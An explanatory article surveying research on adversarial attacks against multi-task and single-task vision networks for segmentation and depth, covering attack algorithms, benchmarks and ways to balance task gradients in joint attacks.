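# Adversarial vulnerability of multi-task and single-task vision networks

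## What are a multi-task network and an adversarial attack?

A multi-task vision network is a neural network that computes several outputs from one image. Driving software, for example, has to identify what each part of a camera image shows (road, pavement, pedestrian) and how far away it is. It can do this with a *semantic segmentation*, which assigns a class label to every pixel, and a *depth map*, which gives the distances. Engineers can train a single-task network for each output, or one multi-task network that produces both.

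Someone who knows how either kind of network works can alter a street image too slightly for a person to notice, yet make the segmentation label road as pavement. Researchers call the altered image an *adversarial example*. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reported that networks with more tasks resist such images better. *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study under a wider range of settings and found no reliable benefit. *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) linked more sharing between tasks to more vulnerability. The three papers used different networks, attacks and measures, so comparing their numbers takes some care.

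### The shared encoder and its decoders

The networks in these studies have a *shared encoder*, or backbone, and a separate *decoder*, or head, for each task. The encoder turns the image x into features, which are arrays of numbers that represent edges and textures in the early layers and larger structures in later ones. Each decoder turns these features into the output for its task. The driving network would have one encoder E and two decoders, one for segmentation and one for depth. Current designs are similar. For example, *AurigaNet* (2026) has one encoder and three decoders, which mark the drivable area, the surrounding traffic and the lanes.

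Training needs a *loss* for every task, a number that grows as the output departs from the correct answer. For segmentation, Ghamizi and colleagues use the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. For depth they use the absolute difference between predicted and true values. If yᵢ is the correct answer for task i, the loss of that task is

Lᵢ(x, yᵢ) = ℓᵢ(Dᵢ(E(x)), yᵢ)

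and training lowers the weighted total

L = Σ wᵢLᵢ

which for the driving network is the segmentation loss times its task weight plus the depth loss times its own. The weights matter because both tasks change the same encoder. At each training step the encoder's parameters W move against the weighted sum of the task gradients:

W ← W − γ Σ wᵢ ∂Lᵢ/∂W

where γ is the step size. As Vandenhende, Georgoulis and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks*, point out, this update can serve the tasks badly when their gradients conflict, and one task can dominate when its gradients are much larger than the rest.

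Researchers weight the tasks differently. Ghamizi and colleagues weight all tasks equally in their base setting. When Mao and colleagues study a single main task, they give it a weight of 1 and each auxiliary task a weight of 0.1 or less. An *auxiliary task* is one that engineers add to training to help the main task. A car that needs only the segmentation could drop the depth decoder after training, and *A Threefold Review on Deep Semantic Segmentation* (2023) distinguishes this arrangement from networks that keep computing every output.

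### Why engineers share layers

The most obvious reason to use a multi-task network is to save computation, since the car runs the encoder once per image instead of twice. Vandenhende and colleagues measured the saving on NYUD-v2, a set of indoor images, and on PASCAL, a set of general photographs with more varied tasks.

| Dataset and tasks | Arrangement | Billion operations per image | Million parameters | Accuracy |
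|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYUD-v2, two tasks | Separate networks | 192 | 80 | Segmentation 43.9, depth error 0.585 |
| NYUD-v2, two tasks | Shared encoder | 133 | 56 | Segmentation 44.4, depth error 0.587 |
| PASCAL, five tasks | Separate networks | 167 | 80 | Baseline |
| PASCAL, five tasks | Shared encoder | 71 | 35 | 2.86% worse on average |

On the indoor images, sharing saved about 30% of the computation and left accuracy roughly unchanged. On PASCAL, it saved more than half, but four of the five tasks got worse. Researchers call this kind of loss *negative transfer*, and stronger encoders have not removed it. *Task-State Adaptation with Prototype Memory for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026) attributes it to tasks needing different features: segmentation works best with features that separate categories and capture context, while depth estimation requires features that vary smoothly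 across a surface and keep distances consistent.

Engineers can also build a *branched* network, in which all tasks share the early layers and the later layers split into separate branches. They do this because early layers pick up edges and corners, which most tasks can use, while deeper layers specialise, an observation Vandenhende and colleagues repeat from earlier work. *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a newer design, where the attention layers of different tasks are strongly correlated at the early stages and nearly independent at the deep ones.

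Zhang and colleagues trained 25 networks for three tasks on indoor images, ranging from no sharing between tasks to a fully shared encoder. With no sharing, three separate networks have 63.83 million parameters in total, while the single network with a fully shared encoder has 21.28 million, a third as many.

### An attack as a search for higher loss

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, define adversarial examples as inputs with small, deliberately worst-case perturbations that lead a model to a wrong answer with high confidence. To find one, the attacker turns training around. Training changes the network's parameters θ to lower the loss on given images. The attacker leaves θ alone and changes the image to raise the loss:

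maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the *perturbation budget*, the largest change that the attacker may make.

The subscript p indicates which norm measures the size of a change. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose the attacker shifts every value in a 256 × 256 colour image by 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. The l-infinity norm is then 0.031 and the l2 norm is about 13.7. If the attacker shifts only one value by 0.031, both norms are 0.031. Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker can change every value by the full budget, whereas under an l2 budget the attacker must choose between large changes to a few values and small changes to all of them. *Critical Checkpoints for Evaluating Defence Models Against Adversarial Attack and Robustness*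 (2022) warns against assuming that a defence which works under one norm will work under the other.

A common budget is ε = 8/255 in the l-infinity norm. An ordinary digital image stores each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers often rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so one level equals 1/255. The attacker may therefore change each value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. If a grey road pixel has the value 100 in each channel, each can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. A value of 3 can fall only to 0, because the attacker clips the altered image to the permitted range to keep it valid, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. Some papers state the budget in levels, so the ε = 4 used by Mao and colleagues means 4/255.

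An attacker has to know the network to compute the gradient of the loss directly. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, define a *white-box* attack as one with full access to the weights and parameters. Few real-world attackers would have that much access, but assuming it makes for a hard test. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, ask that every claim of robustness specify the norm, the budget and the attacker's access. Their example of such a claim is 90% accuracy within an l-infinity distance of 0.031 (about 8/255) against an attacker with full white-box access.

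### FGSM, PGD and APGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, keeps only its sign, and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other attack within an l-infinity budget could increase it more, because the budget limits each value separately and this attack moves each one to its limit. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a variant for an l2 budget, in which the attacker divides the gradient by its l2 norm instead of taking its sign.

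"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also uses the linear case to explain why such small changes do so much damage. If a unit adds up n inputs with weights of average magnitude m, the FGSM perturbation shifts its sum by εmn. Mao and colleagues train their Cityscapes networks on colour images of 680 × 340 pixels, which have 693,600 values each. With ε = 8/255, the sum for such an image moves by 21,760 times the average weight, although no single value moves by more than about 3% of its range.

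Real networks are not linear, and the gradient at the original image soon becomes a poor guide. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size is α. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. The attack begins at a random point within the budget. Ghamizi and colleagues use 25 steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255. Four steps in one direction move a pixel value from its original level to the edge of the budget, leaving most of the steps for corrections. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is a good reason to trust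 the method, though the evidence comes from classifiers of small images, not networks that output a depth map.

PGD still depends on a step size that the user must choose. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts the step size η at checkpoints during the run and keeps the most damaging image so far. It also adds momentum by mixing each new gradient step with part of the previous move.

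zᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + η · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵏ, y)))

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + a(zᵏ⁺¹ − xᵏ) + (1 − a)(xᵏ − xᵏ⁻¹))

The constant a sets the mixture. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss under fixed-step PGD levelled off early, while APGD kept finding images with higher loss. A network that withstands PGD may therefore still fail against APGD with the same budget.

### The datasets

Cityscapes is a dataset of urban driving images. Mao and colleagues use it for segmentation, depth estimation and reconstruction of the input image. It is the closest match to the driving network in the example.

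Taskonomy contains images of indoor scenes, with many more kinds of label. Both Mao and colleagues and Ghamizi and colleagues use the same 11 tasks: semantic segmentation, two forms of depth, surface normals (the direction each surface faces), two kinds of edges, two kinds of keypoints, surface curvature, reshading and image reconstruction.

NYUv2, also written NYUD-v2, is a much smaller indoor set. The version that Vandenhende and colleagues use has 795 training and 654 test images. Its usual tasks are segmentation, depth and surface normals. Researchers still train on it with current encoders. For example, *Single-Input Multi-Output Model Merging* (2025) uses an encoder with 86.6 million parameters, about four times the size of the fully shared network in the attack study by Zhang and colleagues.

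BDD100K is a large collection of driving scenes. Its labels include boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, so it covers object detection as well as the tasks that label every pixel.

### How to measure the damage

For a classifier, the natural measure of an attack is the share of images on which it succeeds. A depth map can be slightly or very wrong, so a success rate would need an arbitrary threshold.

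Each task therefore has its own measure. Segmentation uses the *mean intersection over union* (mIoU). For a single class, such as road, the intersection over union is the number of pixels that the network labels as road and that really are road, divided by the number that meet at least one of these conditions. If 80 pixels meet both conditions and 140 meet at least one, the score is 0.57. The mIoU is the average of this score over all classes, and papers often multiply it by 100.

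*Mean average precision* (mAP) measures how well a network detects objects. A predicted box counts as correct when it overlaps a true box by more than a set amount. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the network finds. mAP averages precision over different levels of recall and then over classes. *Absolute depth error* is the average absolute difference between predicted and true depth, so lower is better.

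To compare tasks with such different scales, Ghamizi and colleagues define the *relative task vulnerability* as the increase in a task's error under attack divided by its clean error, averaged over the test images. If the depth error on a street image rises from 2 to 9 metres, the value for that image is (9 − 2)/2 = 3.5. For segmentation, the error is 1 minus the IoU, so a fall in IoU from 0.75 to 0.25 raises the error from 0.25 to 0.75 and gives a value of 2.

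Zhang and colleagues use *average relative performance* (ARP), the percentage by which the attack worsens each task's usual metrics, averaged over tasks. Despite the name, a higher ARP means more damage. With the same figures, depth worsens by 350%. Segmentation worsens by 67%, because ARP divides the drop in IoU by the clean IoU rather than the clean error. The driving network's ARP is therefore about 208%. Most of that comes from depth. A relative measure can also mislead when the clean error is very small.

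### One task under attack, or all of them

Comparing multi-task and single-task networks raises two questions. The first is how well a network performs a task when only that task is attacked. An attacker who wants a car to misread the road surface may not care about the depth map, and so computes the perturbation from the segmentation loss alone. The researcher then compares the resulting segmentation with that of a network trained only for segmentation, under the same attack and perturbation budget.

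We can also measure how well all the tasks perform under a joint attack, in which a single perturbation has to damage both segmentation and depth. The simplest joint attack raises the sum of the task losses, and stronger ones balance the tasks against each other. Mao and colleagues expect a joint attack to harm any given task less than an attack on that task alone, because the perturbation has to damage several tasks within one budget. A driving network could therefore do well against joint attacks and still fail at segmentation when an attacker targets only that task.

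## Why has most robustness research studied single-task image classifiers?

In 2021, Ghamizi and colleagues wrote that most robustness studies examined single-task networks, and that very few considered the multi-task networks common in real applications. Part of the reason is that researchers first found adversarial examples in image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image, and designed most of their later methods for them. Classifiers are also easier to score, have a shared public benchmark, and need less labelling and fewer training runs.

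### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image x that would make a classifier f give a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here r is the change and m is the number of pixel values. The second condition keeps every value within the permitted range. An exact solution is too hard to compute, so they approximated it with a general-purpose optimisation method. They tested this on classifiers of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), the photograph classifier AlexNet, and a car classifier built on a network trained with about 10 million YouTube images. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in one set as an ostrich.

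They also compared these changes with random noise. For one small digit classifier, deliberately chosen changes averaging 0.058 per pixel caused an error on every image, while random noise of size 0.1, almost twice as large, caused none.

This formulation relies on labels. A closest image classified as an ostrich exists because the classifier's output switches from one label to another at some point. A depth map changes gradually, so it has no such point.

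Goodfellow and colleagues also reported their FGSM results as classification errors. A simple digit classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong, though the perturbation budget was 0.25, about eight times the 8/255 that is common now. A network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, got 87% wrong.

Mądry and colleagues then combined attack and defence in one formula, which they set out for "a standard classification task":

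min over θ of E[ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation δ with the highest loss. The outer part is the defender's problem of choosing parameters θ that keep this worst-case loss low, on average over the data. Training a network this way is called *adversarial training*. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. The formula would work equally well with a depth loss or the weighted total loss of a multi-task network, but all their experiments used classifiers.

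### A classifier is right or wrong

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines *robust accuracy* as the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can try every perturbation, and computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore run attacks and measure the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the classifier on more images.

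This makes it easy to combine attacks. If any attack fools the classifier on an image, the researcher counts that image as a failure, so adding another attack can only make the robustness estimate more accurate.

Ghamizi and colleagues note that a success rate for depth estimation needs a hand-picked threshold. Which attack looks stronger can depend on that threshold. Suppose one attack adds 1 metre to the depth error of every street image, while another adds 10 metres to one image in ten and doesn't affect the rest. Both add 1 metre of error on average. If an attack succeeds when it adds at least half a metre, the first succeeds on 100% of images and the second on 10%. If it has to add at least 5 metres, the first succeeds on none and the second still succeeds on 10%.

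A researcher studying a network with several outputs also has to compare different tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that multi-task networks have no single metric equivalent to a classifier's success rate. One perturbation may do the most harm to an image's segmentation and another to its depth map, so there may be no single worst perturbation to keep. Relative measures such as ARP remove the units but still require a judgement about how much each task matters. ARP counts a 10% loss in segmentation and a 10% loss in depth equally, though a car's designers may consider one worse than the other.

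### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A simple measure did not make early results reliable. Researchers chose their own attacks and settings, and a poorly tuned attack made a defence look better than it was. The paper that introduced APGD, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, also introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune:

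- APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD with a loss based on the gap between the score of the correct class and the best score among the others. It is scaled so that multiplying all scores by a constant makes no difference.
- FAB, which minimises the size of the perturbation needed to change the label.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack, which works without the network's gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks. In a small example in the RobustBench documentation, Croce and colleagues test a CIFAR-10 classifier on 50 images with the two versions of APGD. The classifier labels 46 of the unaltered images correctly. The first version makes it mislabel 19 of these and the second makes it mislabel one more, which leaves 26 correct, a robust accuracy of 52%, compared with 58% under ordinary PGD.

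AutoAttack can't be run unchanged on a depth decoder. Its second loss needs class scores, and FAB needs a label to change.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Its maintainers, Croce and colleagues, run the standard test themselves, with fixed perturbation budgets. They accept only classifiers, and they exclude those that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem for each image. Such designs often make standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust.

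Before RobustBench, researchers commonly tried new attacks on the published networks of just two groups, one of them Mądry's. RobustBench made the networks it tested available for download, so anyone could load dozens of robust classifiers with a line of code and compare a new method with them.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, took stock of the leaderboard and found 186 robust networks.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
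|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

RobustBench ranks image classifiers on their robustness to adversarial attacks and to corruptions such as fog and blur. It has no ranking for segmentation, depth estimation or multi-task networks.

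The common test has made progress easy to follow. Among the CIFAR-10 networks tested with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the most robust in Bunzel's inventory has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% in 2017, using a different attack. For comparison, RobustBench lists a classifier with ordinary training, which scores 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack. The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so activity on the leaderboard may have slowed.

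### Labels and training runs

Each image in MNIST needs one label, the digit it shows, and the training set has 60,000 images. Training a network for segmentation and depth requires a class and a distance for every pixel of each training image. At the image size Mao and colleagues use for Cityscapes, that is 231,200 class labels and as many distances per image. NYUv2, which has both kinds of label, has only 795 training images.

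Multi-task research also requires training many more networks. The 11 Taskonomy tasks can form 55 pairs and 165 groups of three. Each combination needs its own network, and their robustness may differ. Ghamizi and colleagues evaluated 935 multi-task networks, then varied the attack's norm and budget and the network's encoder, because a result for one setting might not hold for another. They describe the training as computationally demanding, and propose ways to estimate the robustness of a combination of tasks from networks that take less compute to train. Researchers who study classifiers can download a trained network and attack it the same day.

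### From one label to a label for every pixel

In 2017, researchers began to attack networks with larger outputs. Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced Dense Adversary Generation, which treats an image as a collection of N targets t₁ to t_N. In segmentation, every pixel is a target. In object detection, the targets are *proposals*, the candidate boxes that the detector goes on to classify. The attacker seeks one perturbation r that makes the network wrong about all of them:

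arg max over c of f_c(X + r, tₙ) ≠ lₙ for every n

Here f_c is the network's score for class c, and lₙ is the correct label of target n. The attacker also picks a random wrong label for each target and tries to make the network choose it. In a street image, the attacker might pick "pavement" for one road pixel and "car" for its neighbour. The method fooled segmentation networks and detectors.

One attack on segmentation and detection treated each task as classification, repeated for every pixel or box. Attacks may have reached these tasks early because both, unlike depth estimation, consist of many decisions between classes, so most of the existing methods still applied.

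In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) tested which kinds of segmentation network are hardest to fool. They attacked a range of designs with FGSM and its iterative variants on Cityscapes and on Pascal VOC, a set of general photographs. Networks that process an image at several scales were more robust to several attacks. Adding a conditional random field, a final stage that adjusts each pixel's label to fit the surrounding ones, also helped against attacks that aimed for any error rather than a particular one. They compared the conditional random field's effect to gradient masking, in which a network appears robust because its gradients mislead the attack.

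Their most important result for multi-task networks is that some accepted findings about classifiers did not carry over to segmentation. For example, Mądry and colleagues had concluded that a classifier needs to be much larger to withstand strong attacks than to label clean images. In the segmentation tests, however, networks with residual connections (shortcuts that let information skip layers) were more robust than far larger networks based on an older design called VGG. Mądry and colleagues were describing networks trained to resist attacks, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to assume that a rule about classifiers holds for a network that outputs a segmentation and a depth map.

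Ghamizi and colleagues cite this work to explain why they avoid Cityscapes. They argue that datasets centred on segmentation have too little variety, and that networks trained on them are vulnerable even when an attacker targets only one task.

*Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) credits Arnab and colleagues with the first attacks on segmentation, but the paper by Xie and colleagues appeared eight months earlier, and Arnab and colleagues claim only the first rigorous evaluation. The 2024 paper also describes two later lines of work. Metzen and colleagues built universal perturbations, fixed patterns that each work on many images. One version makes the network output the same false street scene every time. In the other, the false scene changes as the car moves, which makes it more plausible. Gu and colleagues tested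 whether a perturbation made for one segmentation network also fools another, and found that this happens less often than with classifiers.

Researchers have also started to develop stronger tests for segmentation. In 2023, Croce and Hein, the creators of AutoAttack, published segmentation attacks with Singh. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation: Trying Harder Pays Off* (2024) draws on that work. Segmentation researchers seem to be learning what classifier researchers learned before 2020, that a weak attack makes a network look safer than it is.

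### Does the imbalance persist?

Ghamizi and colleagues kept their statement about the lack of multi-task research in the 2022 conference version of their paper. Zhang and colleagues also call work on multi-task networks scarce. Both groups were introducing studies meant to fill this gap, and neither gives a count. Croce and colleagues cite a count of more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, but it isn't divided by task. The 186 networks on RobustBench don't show how scarce multi-task research is either, because the leaderboard admits only classifiers.

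In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues study attacks on large networks that are trained on a broad collection of images and that engineers reuse as the encoder for many different tasks. They list published attacks on segmentation, object detection, depth estimation, image retrieval, captioning and answering questions about images, so research has moved well beyond classifiers. But each paper on their list describes an attack on one application, with a loss designed for it, and they say that security research still focuses mainly on attacks of this kind. On their account, the 2021 claim is still right that research mostly studies one task at a time.

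Their own attack disturbs the encoder's features without using any task's loss, so it comes closer to the situation of a multi-task network. They also faced the measurement problem, because the tasks they tested have quite different metrics, so they expressed the damage to each task as a percentage of the damage done by an attack designed for that task.

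## How is a network with several outputs attacked?

An attacker can run PGD or APGD on a multi-task network without changing either algorithm. The new decision is which gradient to follow. Each task i has its own loss Lᵢ and therefore its own gradient with respect to the image, gᵢ = ∂Lᵢ/∂x. The attacker has to turn these gradients into a single direction d before taking a step:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(d))

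Most of the attacks below differ only in how they compute d.

### Attacking one task

The simplest choice is d = gᵢ, the gradient of a single task's loss Lᵢ. The attacker then solves the same problem as for a single-task network.

Ghamizi and colleagues use this attack to model an attacker who can access only one output or wants to disrupt a particular one. The other outputs may also get worse because all decoders use the same features, but the attack does nothing to ensure this. When Zhang and colleagues attacked only segmentation or only depth on NYUv2, the surface normal predictions got only slightly worse. A selective attack also tries to keep the other outputs intact.

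### Adding up the losses

To damage all tasks with one perturbation, the obvious method is to attack the sum of their losses:

d = Σ gᵢ

Zhang and colleagues call this attack Total. It suits cases where the attacker can't target the tasks separately, or where the system combines several outputs into one decision. For example, a car might brake only if the segmentation shows a pedestrian and the depth map shows that the pedestrian is nearby.

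The sum works well only if the gradients have similar sizes. Suppose an image has four pixels, the segmentation loss is 4 and the depth loss is 0.4.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation gradient | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Depth gradient | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Sum | 8.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

All four sums are positive, so the attacker increases every pixel value, taking the step (+, +, +, +). We estimate the effect on each loss by multiplying each pixel's change by its gradient and adding the results. Per unit of step size, the segmentation loss changes by 8 + 2 + 1 + 1 = +12 and the depth loss by 0.1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.4. The attacker meant to damage both tasks, but this step improves the depth map. An attack on segmentation alone would take the same step.

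*Gradient dominance* occurs when one task's gradient is so large that it determines the attack's direction for all tasks. This can easily happen because the losses have unrelated scales. Zhang and colleagues use cross-entropy for segmentation and absolute difference for depth, and there is no reason a unit of one should be equivalent to a unit of the other. In their NYUv2 tests, the Total attack distributed damage across the tasks much as the segmentation-only attack did.

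Results from Ghamizi and colleagues on Taskonomy fit this explanation. They trained a network for segmentation and depth with equal task weights and attacked it with PGD. The relative task vulnerability of segmentation was 0.86 when they attacked only segmentation and 0.85 when they attacked both tasks, so the joint attack was almost as effective against segmentation. For depth, the value fell from 5.74 under a depth-only attack to 1.99 under the joint attack.

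### Adding up the signs

One way to remove the difference in scale is to take the sign of each gradient before adding:

d = Σ sign(gᵢ)

Zhang and colleagues call this SignTotal. In the example, the segmentation signs are (+, +, +, +) and the depth signs are (+, −, −, +). They add up to (2, 0, 0, 2), so the attacker changes only the first and last pixels. This raises the segmentation loss by 9 and the depth loss by 0.4, but leaves half the pixels unused.

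SignTotal also discards useful information. Pixel 2 affects the segmentation loss twice as much as pixel 3, but SignTotal weights them equally. With three tasks, two tasks that hardly depend on a pixel can outweigh a third that depends on it heavily. Zhang and colleagues conclude that completely ignoring the size of the gradients also weakens the attack.

### Training a generator

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Task Adversarial Attack*, built their attack (MTA) differently. PGD solves a new optimisation problem for every image. MTA instead trains a second network, a *generator*, which then produces perturbations directly. The generator is itself a multi-task network, with a shared encoder f and a decoder hᵢ for each task under attack. For an image x, the perturbation for task i is

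vᵢ = S(hᵢ(f(x)))

where S shrinks the result if it exceeds the perturbation budget. The attacker can also feed the generator a random pattern instead of an image, which gives one universal perturbation per task.

During training, the generator's parameters change so as to minimise

Σ −(1/M) log Lᵢ(x + vᵢ, yᵢ)

averaged over the training images, where M is the number of tasks. Making −log Lᵢ smaller makes the loss Lᵢ larger. Guo and colleagues found that the logarithm mattered a good deal, because it reduces the domination of some tasks by others. The reason is that the gradient of log Lᵢ is gᵢ/Lᵢ. If we measure depth in millimetres instead of metres, the depth loss and its gradient both become a thousand times larger, and the ratio stays the same.

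MTA was tested on a multi-task network for NYUv2 with an l-infinity budget of 5/255 and compared with an earlier method that trains a separate generator for each task.

| | Unaltered images | Separate generators | MTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (mIoU) | 18.63 | 1.34 | 1.29 |
| Absolute depth error | 0.63 | 1.85 | 1.80 |
| Mean error of surface normals | 33.0° | 69.2° | 69.7° |
| Generator parameters (million) | – | 3.77 | 1.33 |
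| Time for three perturbations (ms) | – | 342 | 126 |

The damage is about the same, so sharing an encoder here mostly saves computing resources. The perturbations also worked, though less well, on a second multi-task network that the generator had not been trained to attack, reducing its mIoU from 21.00 to 8.84.

MTA produces one perturbation for each of the three tasks. These are useful against separate networks that each receive their own copy of an image. A driving network with a shared encoder receives only one image, so the attacker must choose one of the three perturbations. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't count MTA as an attack on all tasks at once.

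### Changing the weights during the attack

Ghamizi and colleagues developed *weighted gradient descent* (WGD), partly to test whether well-chosen task weights protect a network. WGD produces a single perturbation, and it adjusts the weight of each task at every step. It first calculates how much each task's loss has grown since the start of the attack:

L̃ᵢ(t) = Lᵢ(t) / Lᵢ(0)

It then divides this ratio by its average over the tasks, and uses the result as the weight:

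rᵢ(t) = L̃ᵢ(t) / mean(L̃(t))

d = Σ rᵢ gᵢ

The aim was for the attack to also affect tasks that contribute little to the total loss. The formula comes from GradNorm, a method for balancing tasks during training. In training, a high ratio identifies a task whose loss is falling slowly, and a larger weight helps it catch up. An attack is meant to raise losses, so a high ratio instead identifies the task that the attacker has already damaged most.

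In the four-pixel example, both ratios start at 1, so WGD takes the same first step as Total. With a step size of 0.1, the segmentation loss rises from 4 to 5.2 and the depth loss falls from 0.4 to 0.36. The ratios are now 1.3 and 0.9, so WGD raises the weight of segmentation, which already dominated, to 1.18 and lowers the weight of depth to 0.82.

Even so, Ghamizi and colleagues report that WGD does far more damage than PGD. For the network with segmentation and depth, the relative task vulnerability of depth was 1.99 under the joint PGD attack and 12.86 under WGD. The weights probably don't explain this increase. They can't affect a network trained only for depth, because its single task always has a weight of 1, yet that network's vulnerability also rose, from 5.61 under PGD to 13.57 under WGD. Something else must differ between the two attacks, perhaps the number or size of the steps.

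### Dividing each gradient by its loss

The *dynamic gradient balancing attack* (DGBA) of Zhang and colleagues starts from a different objective. It tries to maximise the average relative increase in loss:

(1/n) Σ [Lᵢ(x + δ, yᵢ) − Lᵢ(x, yᵢ)] / Lᵢ(x, yᵢ)

where n is the number of tasks. Under this objective, a rise in the depth loss from 0.4 to 0.8 is worth as much as a rise in the segmentation loss from 4 to 8. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so DGBA treats each loss as a linear function of the pixels near the current image. Each pixel then makes its own separate contribution, and the best choice is to move it by the full step in whichever direction increases the objective:

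d = Σ gᵢ / Lᵢ

In the example, dividing the segmentation gradient by 4 gives (2, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and dividing the depth gradient by 0.4 gives (0.25, −1, −1, 0.75). The sum is (2.25, −0.5, −0.75, 1), so the step is (+, −, −, +). The segmentation loss rises by 8 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 6 and the depth loss by 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2. The segmentation loss rises half as much as it did with Total, but both tasks now get worse.

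DGBA recalculates the losses at every step. As a task's loss grows, its weight shrinks, and the attack shifts towards tasks it has damaged less. WGD does the opposite. Zhang and colleagues argue that WGD favours tasks the attack has already disturbed strongly, and so may amplify the dominance it was meant to correct. They give this as the likely reason why DGBA did more damage at every perturbation budget they tried. The DGBA direction is also the gradient of Σ log Lᵢ, the quantity that MTA's generator is trained to increase. DGBA and MTA therefore balance the tasks in the same way, but DGBA does so for a single perturbation.

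Zhang and colleagues estimate that, at a budget of 8/255, the terms ignored by the linear approximation amount to less than 0.4% of the linear term. This estimate is probably too low, because their bound leaves out the interactions between different pixels. The iterative versions of DGBA depend less on the approximation because they compute new gradients after every small step.

The balancing adds almost no computation. It works with any gradient-based attack, including FGSM, PGD and APGD, because the attacker only has to replace the single-task gradient with the balanced sum.

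### The attacks on one network

Zhang and colleagues ran these attacks on a network for NYUv2 whose three tasks (segmentation, surface normals and depth) share the whole encoder. They used an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The table gives the ARP, the average percentage by which each attack worsened performance on the three tasks.

| Attack | ARP with PGD | ARP with APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation only | 46.65 | 56.39 |
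| Surface normals only | 53.36 | 69.60 |
| Depth only | 105.74 | 133.54 |
| Total (summed loss) | 58.79 | 67.42 |
| SignTotal | 83.56 | 88.10 |
| Weighted sum, best fixed weights | 75.88 | 109.36 |
| DGBA | 88.51 | 108.57 |

Total is clearly the weakest of the joint attacks. SignTotal does better even though it discards the size of the gradients, which suggests that dominance was a more serious problem on this network than losing that information.

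For the weighted sum, Zhang and colleagues tried combinations of fixed weights in steps of 0.1 and kept the best one for each network. DGBA had a higher ARP than the best weighted sum in 49 of 50 comparisons, and the exception is the APGD result in the table. Searching for weights is also slow, since three tasks require trying 36 combinations.

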